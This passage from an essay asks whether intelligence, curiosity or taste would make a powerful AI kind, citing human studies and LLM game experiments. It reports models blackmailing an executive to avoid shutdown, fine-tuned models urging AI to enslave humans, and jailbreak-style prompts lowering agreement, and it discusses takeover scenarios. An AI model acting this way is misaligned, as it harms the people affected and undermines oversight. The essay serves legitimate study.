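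The second half is stronger, because language models do learn from people who care about one another. But people also write propaganda, fraudulent emails and novels narrated by murderers, and a good predictor of text must be able to continue those too. The model's behavior therefore depends on the prompt and its later training. The paper itself warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and that users may get around safeguards. These risks make it hard to accept that any particular harmful suggestion has zero probability.

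The paper also argues that language models have no goals of their own, only those their users give them. If so, they may be harmless in themselves, but they aren't benevolent in the sense used here. Whether such a model helped or harmed the weaker party would depend largely on who was using it.

Scott Aaronson makes a more modest claim in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?*, a 2023 blog post. He accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but doubts that intelligence and goals are independent in practice. He says that some brilliant, widely read people now care mostly about heroin, but that something usually had to separate their goals from their intelligence. He adds that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent in practice should also doubt that education makes people morally better.

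Aaronson's comparison gives some reason to expect that an AI that learned from all of human culture would not end up with a completely arbitrary goal. But education works on children who already have human emotions, and it may do much less for a mind without them. An ordinary part of training, such as a badly chosen reward, could also keep an AI from developing good goals as it becomes more intelligent.

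### Intelligence and cooperation among people

The political scientist Rafizadeh writes in Arab News that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, because they see more clearly how cruelty harms everyone. He thinks a superintelligence might discover that domination is self-defeating. But he says he is not using the usual definition of intelligence. If his definition already includes some kindness, we can infer little from this correlation about a machine that is good at planning and engineering.

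People who score higher on standard intelligence tests commit fewer recorded crimes on average. The pattern is similar for executive function, which covers skills such as planning and resisting impulses. Antisocial groups score about 0.62 standard deviations lower on tests of executive function than comparison groups. The gap is substantial, but if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random member of the antisocial group would still outscore a random member of the comparison group about a third of the time.

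It is also unclear whether people with higher scores care more about potential victims. They may instead have better ways of earning money, foresee the punishment, or be harder to catch. None of these would restrain an AI that had no reason to fear the police.

Experiments can better separate kindness from foresight. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) had 792 people play games for money. In most sessions that tested intelligence, they put people with higher and lower scores into separate groups without telling them why. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns the following points per round.

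| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

Defecting always earns more in a single round, whatever the partner does. But each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a player who defected for two extra points risked losing far more later.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With practice, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both partners had cooperated. Proto and colleagues think these players sometimes failed to stick to their own strategy when a small immediate gain was available.

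When the chance of another round fell to 50%, the gap largely disappeared, and cooperation was low in both groups except in one unusual session. A calculation shows why a selfish player might behave this way. Suppose she can either always defect, or cooperate until her partner defects and defect from then on. If both players choose the cooperative strategy and the chance of another round is 75%, each can expect 48 / (1 − 0.75) = 192 points.

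| Chance of another round | Your strategy | Partner starts by cooperating | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Start by cooperating | 192 | 87 |
| 75% | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | Start by cooperating | 96 | 37 |
| 50% | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

In the longer game, starting by cooperating gains 67 points if the partner does the same and loses 13 if the partner always defects, so it is the better choice when the chance of a cooperative partner is above 13/80, or about 16%. In the shorter game, the possible gain falls to 21 points, so the chance has to be above 38%. A selfish player therefore has much less reason to cooperate in the shorter game, but a player who cared about her partner would still have that concern as a reason.

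Other results suggest that the more intelligent players were better strategists rather than kinder people. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Unlike intelligence, agreeableness (a personality trait that includes altruism and trust) predicted whether someone cooperated in the first round, although its effect faded.

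When people with higher and lower intelligence scores played together, both groups cooperated more and their earnings converged. The more intelligent players do not seem to have exploited the others, but nobody had told the players their partners' scores.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested what happens when players know their partners' intelligence scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, this information reduced cooperation because more intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. The more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome when the two outcomes were not very unequal, but gave way when the inequality was greater.

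These findings bear more directly on how the strong treat the weak. A player who expects a less able partner to make mistakes has less reason to rely on that partner, even without ill will. An AI that saw people as unreliable could reason the same way.

### What psychopaths know

Railton treats psychopathy as suggestive evidence that intelligence and moral concern are fundamentally connected. He cites research showing that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, for themselves as well as others, contrary to their popular image as cold but brilliant and self-controlled. These problems make it hard for them to keep to long-term plans or stay in relationships. If people who lack moral concern also tend to think less well, moral concern and the ability to think well may develop together.

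Psychopaths' problems with attention and impulses might cause their lack of concern, or something else might cause both. It also matters whether psychopaths fail to recognise what is wrong or recognise it and don't care. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, healthy people and delinquents who were not psychopaths. All three groups thought it was worse to harm someone through physical contact than from a distance, even when the harm would produce a better result overall.

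*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) likewise found a difference between what people judged acceptable and what they said they would do. Psychopathic traits affected only the second. *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests that psychopaths may have too little motivation to act on what they know, and cites evidence that they find moral conflicts less unpleasant.

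Other studies do find gaps in what psychopaths know. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential early finding that people legally classified as having psychopathic disorder had trouble telling moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews newer work that separates three influences on people's answers to moral dilemmas: consequences, moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. People with more psychopathic traits consistently gave less weight to moral norms, but results on the weight they gave to consequences were mixed.

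*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 people and found a small but statistically significant link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Results may be mixed partly because most experiments test judgements about physical harm. In three studies reported in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015), psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about injuring them.

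The results about fear give Railton some support, since people who are unmoved by others' fear may learn less about when it is wrong to frighten them. But psychopaths seem to share most of our moral knowledge despite lacking much of our concern. An AI might not even have this gap in its moral knowledge, because it can learn about fear from what frightened people have written. The human evidence therefore makes it more plausible that a machine could have excellent moral skill and no benevolence.

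### How people treat less intelligent animals

Humans are much more intelligent than pigs in most respects, and many people know that pigs can suffer. But people slaughter well over a billion pigs a year, mostly for food that they could replace with something else. Few people who eat pork want pigs to suffer, but they give the animals' welfare too little weight to change what they buy. A superintelligence with only a little benevolence might treat us the same way.

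Supporters of this view usually argue that moral concern has widened over time. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning helped to widen it. Once people defend their conduct to others with general reasons, they find it hard to explain why those reasons apply only to their own family, tribe or species. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries now protect farm and laboratory animals. If a few centuries of reflection can widen concern this far, a superintelligence might go further in much less time.

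However, animal farming has expanded even as concern for animals has grown, and people now kill several times as many pigs a year as they did in the early 1960s. Some of the progress may also have causes other than reasoning. People who no longer need horses to pull carts give up little by protecting them, and some human groups gained rights partly because they could organise and strike. Pigs can't put pressure on people in this way, and people might not be able to put pressure on a superintelligence.

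Singer's argument also depends on people already caring about someone and wanting to justify themselves to others. Reasoning can extend their concern because consistency requires them to treat similar cases alike. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such concern for reasoning to extend.

### Good answers and good conduct

Language models now give moral advice that people find impressive. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure perception, so they don't show that the advice was right. Even if it was, that would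 be evidence of moral skill rather than benevolence.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested which actions a model would choose in situations from science fiction. They had a language model recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works and write alternatives. People then judged 264 possible answers to 51 questions. One question is whether the model, in the position of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, should turn humans into paperclips.

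The table shows how often the choices agreed with human judgements. The "constitution" is a list of ethical rules drawn from science fiction, and the adversarial prompts were attempts to make the model choose badly.

| Who was choosing | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| The robots and AI systems in the stories | 21.2% |
| The model | 79.4% |
| The model with a constitution | 95.8% |
| The model under adversarial prompts | 23.3% |
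| The model with a constitution, under adversarial prompts | 92.3% |

The 79.4% agreement supports the view that models absorb a good deal of human morality from text. But agreement fell to 23.3% when the prompt changed, and changing a prompt doesn't make a model less capable or erase what it has learned. The model could evidently identify better answers and still choose worse ones. A list of rules restored almost all of the agreement, so good choices depended heavily on the instructions the model was given. The test also measures only which answers a model selects, and a model might act differently when it has a task to complete.

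*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from Anthropic, tested how 16 models from several companies behaved when given control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway.

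The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, and the models may have suspected a test. The models also date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But a model could state the objection to blackmail and resort to it anyway, which matters for the claim that moral understanding brings good conduct.

### When one bad habit spreads

If training gives a model its good conduct, further training may be able to remove it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. When asked a set of selected questions on unrelated subjects, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

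The model's hostility seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the flawed code. In another version, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write similar code but did not become hostile in general.

Others have found the same effect with different training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic" character and helped to control the effect. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed most of the damage.

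The experiments support one part of the hopeful view. A model seems to learn from human writing that some kinds of conduct go together, much as a reader expects a character who cheats his customers to lie to his friends. Training a model to behave badly in one way can therefore make it behave badly in others, and training it to behave well in one way might also improve its other behavior. The success of training on a few hundred good examples is encouraging.

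But the same evidence counts against a fundamental connection between intelligence and concern for others. If there were one, making a model hostile should have seriously damaged its thinking, yet the hostile models could still hold a coherent conversation and write working code. Their dispositions shifted together from good to bad, but the models remained capable. Only 6,000 examples were also enough to change the conduct of a model that had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so whatever concern it had absorbed was fairly easy to remove.

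### Building in something like a mother's care

According to Rafizadeh, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, suggests deliberately giving AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they value people's well-being as a mother values her child's. He does not rely on intelligence to make them kind. Hinton has pointed to a mother and her baby as the only case we know of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A baby's crying can get its mother out of bed, although she is stronger and cleverer.

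The example shows that a far more capable being can be benevolent toward a weaker one. It also suggests that the benevolence comes from something other than intelligence. A rat is far less intelligent than a human mother, yet she nurses her pups and fetches them when they stray from the nest. Mothers care for their young because evolution favoured those whose young survived, and human intelligence later made that care more skilful. AI systems have no such history, so under Hinton's proposal developers would have to create the care themselves.

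Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a parent's devotion, since a system that only imitated it could earn the same rewards in training. A mother's care is also selective. A bear will risk her life for her cubs and attack a hiker who comes too close, so developers would have to make an AI treat everyone as its child, not just its makers or the people who paid for it. Human parents also overrule their children for the children's own good, but expect to do so less as the children grow up. People would not grow up to match a superintelligence, so it might keep making their decisions indefinitely.

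## Whether a sense of beauty or a love of culture would protect people

A powerful AI might spare people without anything like a parent's devotion, because it loves what they create or finds them fascinating to watch. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the Grok models, thinks an AI should value truth, be curious and have a sense of beauty. He says such an AI "will care about us", according to the quotation site Quotewise.

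### Skill, appreciation and attachment

Aesthetic skill is the ability to make good art or judge art well. Appreciation means being moved by art, or at least valuing it for its own sake. Attachment means valuing the people who make art, and is the only one of the three that amounts to benevolence.

A system could be skilled at judging beauty without appreciating it. Suppose a developer trains a program on millions of photographs and the ratings people gave them, until it can predict how much people will like a new one. The program could pick the winner of a competition and point out flaws in the other entries. But its goal is to predict ratings, and correctly predicting that people will find a photograph dull meets that goal just as well as predicting that they will love it.

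A system could also appreciate what people create without being attached to the people. An AI whose final goal is for the world to contain as much beautiful choral music as possible would look after choirs at first. Once it could synthesise better singing than any choir, it would have no further use for the singers. An AI attached to the singers would want them to live well even after they lost their voices.

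Human collectors have behaved similarly. In 1897, British troops sacked Benin City, in what is now Nigeria, and carried off thousands of bronzes and ivories. European museums bought many of them and came to admire them as great art, but that admiration did not give the people of Benin their kingdom back.

### What blind comparisons measure

AI systems already have considerable aesthetic skill. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and used the first poems it produced instead of choosing the best. Then 1,634 people each read five real poems and five imitations and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance.

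In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and on average they preferred the imitations. But about 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry no more than a few times a year, and Porter and Machery suggest that such readers liked the imitations partly because they were easier to understand.

Expert readers were harder to please. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of creative writing programmes and several AI models to imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. The table gives the odds ratios for expert readers, with values below 1 favouring the human writers and values above 1 favouring the AI.

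| What experts judged | AI with instructions and examples | AI after further training on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

The further training and text generation together cost a median of $81 per author. The training greatly improved the model's skill, but few people would conclude that it had made the model love the author's novels.

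People did only a little better than chance at telling AI pictures from human ones. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024) that about 11,000 of his readers had tried to sort 50 pictures, with a median score of 60%. The two pictures they liked best were both by AI. Alexander had selected the pictures by hand, so we can't infer from the result how a typical AI picture would do.

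All of these experiments measured how people responded to the work. To test whether a model appreciates art, researchers would have to study what it does when art competes with its other goals, for example by checking whether it gives up some reward to save a poem that nobody will ever ask it about. They would also have to rule out that it had merely learned to act like someone who loves poetry.

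In the poetry experiment, participants gave lower ratings when Porter and Machery told them that a machine had written the poems, whether or not this was true. Part of our enjoyment of a poem seems to come from thinking that another person wrote it. If an AI came to appreciate art in the same way, it would have some interest in the artist as well as the work, but artists who are already dead could satisfy that interest.

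### Whether good taste goes with good character

Immanuel Kant describes a similar reaction to flowers in section 42 of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). A man out walking alone admires a wildflower, a bird or an insect, and would be sorry if nature lacked such things, even though they bring him no benefit. If he discovers that someone has tricked him with artificial flowers, his interest disappears, although they look exactly like real ones.

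Kant thinks that someone who habitually takes this kind of interest in natural beauty probably has a good character, or at least a mind well suited to moral feeling. He doesn't think this is true of art connoisseurs. He says they are usually vain and self-willed, and may have even less claim than other people to be devoted to moral principles. The man admiring a wildflower is alone, so he can't be doing it to impress anyone, as an art lover might be.

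According to Kant, only someone who already cares about morality takes a deeper interest in natural beauty. Moral people want the world to be a place where good aims can succeed, and natural beauty looks to them like a hint that nature suits our purposes. If Kant is right, a love of wildflowers is a sign of good character but doesn't produce it, so engineers could not make an AI moral by giving it that love.

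The man in Kant's example also wants only that the flower exist, and a flower has no plans he could interfere with. People would want much more than existence from an AI that admired them.

The critic George Steiner gave the best-known counterexample to the idea that art makes people humane. In *Language and Silence* (1967), he observed that a man could read Goethe or Rilke in the evening, play Bach and Schubert, and go to work at Auschwitz in the morning. Steiner rejected the explanation that such a man had not understood what he read. If he was right, a person can appreciate art deeply and still be completely indifferent to human life, or hate it.

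A love of music protected a few people at Auschwitz. The cellist Anita Lasker-Wallfisch survived partly because the camp's women's orchestra needed a cellist, and she remembered playing Schumann's *Träumerei* for the camp doctor Josef Mengele. The SS wanted music, which gave them a reason to keep some musicians alive while they continued to murder other prisoners. An AI that loved human culture without being attached to people might likewise protect only those whose work it wanted.

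Steiner's example shows that taste does not guarantee kindness, but it does not show that the two are unrelated. Most people who love Goethe never kill anyone, but neither do most people who have never read him, so we can't infer much about the effect of reading Goethe from the good behaviour of his admirers.

### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk relies more on curiosity than on beauty. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He thought this was safer than programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to choose whose morality to use. Alexander quotes these remarks and criticises the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

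Musk repeated the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Elon Musk* (February 2026). He called Mars "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks, and said that an AI that eliminated humanity would lose information and gain only a tiny number of extra robots. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. He also compared our future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview.

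The best part of this argument is that an AI would have to give up very little to keep people. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Musk says that only about half a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. An AI that could collect all the rest would give up only that fraction by leaving us our sunlight. As we saw earlier, this does not help if an AI gives people no weight at all, but a curious AI would give them some. An AI still confined to Earth would have to give up much more, because it would be competing with people for resources.

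Even if an AI is curious, it may not value knowledge for its own sake. The online post *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that the most common reason to be interested in truth is that it helps us make useful predictions. A paperclip maximiser would study people closely to predict what they would do, and stop when it had learned enough to prevent them from interfering.

Patel also challenged the connection between seeking truth and being good, noting that some physicists did excellent science in Nazi Germany. Musk replied that people trapped in a system do physics within that system, and mentioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. But von Braun's case supports Patel, because he had to get the physics right for his V-2 rockets to work, yet concentration camp prisoners built them.

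### What a curious mind might prefer to people

Musk compares humanity with rocks, but a superintelligence would have many other options. Patel suggested that people might be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many identical robots would be dull, and Patel pointed out that an AI could build a million different kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that if an AI wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest answer to find is "nowhere". The AI could make the universe easier to understand by removing the complicated parts.

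Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks, or scan everyone and run simulations that use few resources. It might also lose interest in human flourishing, much as scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what they wanted to know and gone back to less pleasant experiments. After a thousand years of human flourishing, he suggests, an AI might prefer to see intelligent lizard-people.

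What happens to people therefore depends on what exactly interests the AI.

| What the AI wants | What would satisfy it | What could happen to people |
|---|---|---|
| A record of human culture | Books, recordings and scans | It could let them die out |
| Knowledge of how people behave | Experiments and simulations | It could hold them captive or replace them with models |
| Something new and complex | Any sufficiently unusual creatures | It could replace them with something stranger |
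| To see what free people will do | People living freely | It would protect their freedom while it stayed interested |

Only the last row is close to what Musk has in mind. An AI could coherently be curious about it, and an AI that interfered with people would spoil what it wanted to observe. A simulation might not be accurate enough to replace them. But curiosity in general doesn't favour the last row over the first three.

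The problem gets worse when we define "interesting" precisely. One simple definition is the amount of information something contains. In the 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, because a reader can often guess the next letter. Random typing with 26 letters and a space carries log₂ 27, about 4.75 bits per character. By this measure, a page of random typing is roughly four to eight times as interesting as a page of *Hamlet*. Alexander makes the same objection when he imagines an AI that replaces people with random noise.

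Something like this has happened in experiments. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues trained agents by rewarding them for encountering things they could not predict (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). The researchers then put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel to another random image. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze, because the television kept showing it images it could not predict.

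The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a better definition in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), which he also applies to art. An observer finds data interesting when it discovers a pattern that lets it store them more compactly:

Reward = L(before) − L(after)

Here L is the number of bits the observer needs to store what it has seen, before and after it discovers a pattern. The observer earns nothing from random noise, which contains no pattern to discover. It would earn a great deal from human history at first. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 units of memory to store its records of us, and successive discoveries reduce this to 600, 550 and 549. Its rewards are 400, 50 and 1. After that, it would earn more by studying something else.

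This definition solves the problem of noise but makes boredom part of the goal. Musk could reply that people keep inventing things, so there will always be new patterns to find. That would protect us only if we supplied new patterns faster than anything else the AI could make from the same matter.

Developers also don't know how to give an AI exactly the kind of curiosity they want. Alexander imagines rewarding an AI for behaving curiously, so that it explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. But the AI might really have learned to want certainty about where every atom in the solar system is, and it would be most certain if it emptied the solar system. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could ask it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people.

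Musk accepts some of this uncertainty. He told Patel that his predictions about Grok were "only probabilities" and that trying to give it a good mission was better than not trying. This is a reasonable defence of including curiosity among an AI's goals. Alexander agrees that understanding the universe is an admirable goal, but he objects to making it the whole plan for safety.

In an interview that *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December 2026, Musk relied less on the idea that humans are interesting. He said that a superintelligence should ideally guard humanity and that its goal could be to maximise humanity's collective freedom of action, according to Huxiu's translation of the interview (2026). He also suggested that people could serve as a safeguard if digital minds proved unreliable, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026).

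An AI that wanted people to be free would not have to find them interesting. But developers would then be building in a concern for people directly, so Musk's 2023 objection would apply to his own proposal. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he describes freedom of action and thought as American values and says that they "are not worldwide", so someone would still have to choose whose values to use.

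### Whether preferring human culture is parochial

Some people think we should not mind if AI replaces us. Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win, and called him a "specieist" for taking the side of humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed us all, and called it arrogant to think that our form of life should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It.

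This charge has some merit. People find faces, birdsong and sunsets beautiful partly because of how humans evolved, and a mind with a different history might love things that mean nothing to us. It would be unreasonable to demand that it share our taste.

However, someone can welcome other kinds of art and still object to killing the people who make ours. A city would be wrong to demolish an inhabited village to build an opera house, even a magnificent one. Sutton observes that we succeeded earlier forms of life, but being outlived by one's successors is different from being killed by them.

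Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the assumption that whatever replaced us would be valuable. They say they care about all minds, including those that run on transistors and want nothing humans want, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they expect most goals an AI might have to produce very little of value, even by this cosmopolitan standard. Most possible minds do not value variety or the welfare of others. One that took control early could fill its part of the universe with whatever it wanted and leave no room for any other civilisation, human or alien.

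Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone on Earth, then the inhabitants of other worlds, and uses their stars to stage puppet shows across many galaxies. The shows are extremely complex, because the puppets never say the same thing twice. But nobody is watching, and the AI has no feelings. If something has value only when a conscious being enjoys it or cares about it, the shows have no value, however complex they are.

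The parable is a good answer to the view that intelligence or complexity is enough to make a future worthwhile. It is less effective against someone who expects AI systems to be conscious and to enjoy what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would not necessarily be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Their claim about "most" goals is also little help in predicting which goals developers will produce. A model trained on human writing might pick up some of our fondness for variety, though perhaps in a distorted form, as the AI in the parable did.

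Page could object that the cosmopolitan standard is a human preference, but so is his own view that the best intelligence should win. He would also need a standard for judging which intelligence is best. If the standard is power, the winner is best by definition, even if its only goal is to make paperclips. If the standard is the richness of a mind's experience or its concern for others, he needs evidence beyond the victory itself that the winner would have these qualities.

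## How stronger AI systems treat weaker ones in experiments

Researchers can test whether AI systems show concern for others by having them play games for points or bargain over goods. Many researchers use the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which defecting earns a player more in a single round, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. In a common version, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

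The public goods game creates a similar problem for a group. Each player receives some tokens and puts any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing:

Payoff = tokens kept + m × (total in the pot) / n

Here m is the multiplier and n is the number of players. Suppose seven players receive 20 tokens each and m is 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If one player keeps her tokens while the other six give everything, she ends with about 47 and each of the others ends with about 27. If nobody gives anything, each player ends with 20.

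### Similar skill, different conduct

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. The models were fairly similar in skill, scoring from 0.62 to 0.85 on coordination and from 0.54 to 0.90 on strategic depth, or anticipating how other players will reason. But their average cooperation rates over ten games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once.

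A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Still, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so we can't infer much about a particular model from its developer.

Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. The cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, while that of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. If greater capability pushed models strongly toward or away from cooperation, we would expect both developers' rates to move in the same direction.

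Some comparisons suggest that more capable models cooperate more. Anthropic's larger models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini.

However, the larger models played only against scripts, such as "tit-for-tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The smaller models also played against one another. The table shows how this difference may have affected two of the Claude models.

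| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the opponent had just cooperated | 50% | 72% |
| Cooperation after the opponent cooperated | 68.5% | 92.8% |
| Cooperation after the opponent defected | 5.1% | 4.5% |

These figures imply that, after the first round, Haiku cooperated about 37% of the time and Opus about 68%. If Haiku had responded the same way but met cooperation as often as Opus did, its rate would have been about 51%. The difference in opponents could therefore account for nearly half of the gap. Opus may have earned some of that extra cooperation, though, since tit-for-tat answers cooperation with cooperation.

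### The final round

Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. A player who defects in the last round cannot be punished for it later, so cooperation in that round is better evidence of concern for the other player than earlier cooperation.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in the ninth round and 57% in the tenth, while people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Claude also cooperated more than Gemini in the earlier rounds, but by at most about 21 percentage points.

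Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not have thought about what the last round allowed them to do. Their opponents were short programs with no interests of their own, so at best the result shows how Claude treats something its prompt describes as another player. The result also doesn't hold for every Claude model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 61% in the ninth round to 32% in the tenth.

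### Whether reasoning makes models less generous

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason step by step were less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers, with and without this kind of reasoning, in single-round games. These included the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with a recipient who cannot refuse. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model without reasoning and the second is for the model with it.

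| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public goods | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version (Google) | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

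When the same researchers had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its rate of cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included ensuring "self-interest". The fall may therefore be partly due to what the model thought about rather than how much it thought.

They also put GPT-4o and o1, the better reasoner, into groups of four that played repeatedly. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less and benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but it still earned less than it would have in a cooperative group. After ten rounds, groups made up only of GPT-4o had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups made up only of o1.

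*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the seven-player game described above and let players pay to reward or punish one another. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, gave 18.7. But more reasoning did not always reduce giving, since another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting and 12.6 on its high one.

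Later experiments have weakened the general claim that reasoning makes models selfish. In Affonso's games, turning on reasoning hardly changed how often Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated (39.8% without reasoning and 39.3% with it) or how often Gemini 2.5 Flash did (28.5% and 26.5%). DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. They responded strongly to their partner's strategy and always cooperated in a game where cooperating was also in their own interest. Older models without reasoning had failed to do so. The newer models are therefore better players, but a selfish player would also cooperate in that game.

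Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.3-70B gave almost everything in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and it cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026). But it cooperated only 20% of the time across Affonso's ten cooperation games. The games and prompts differed, but a model with strong, stable concern for other players should not vary this much.

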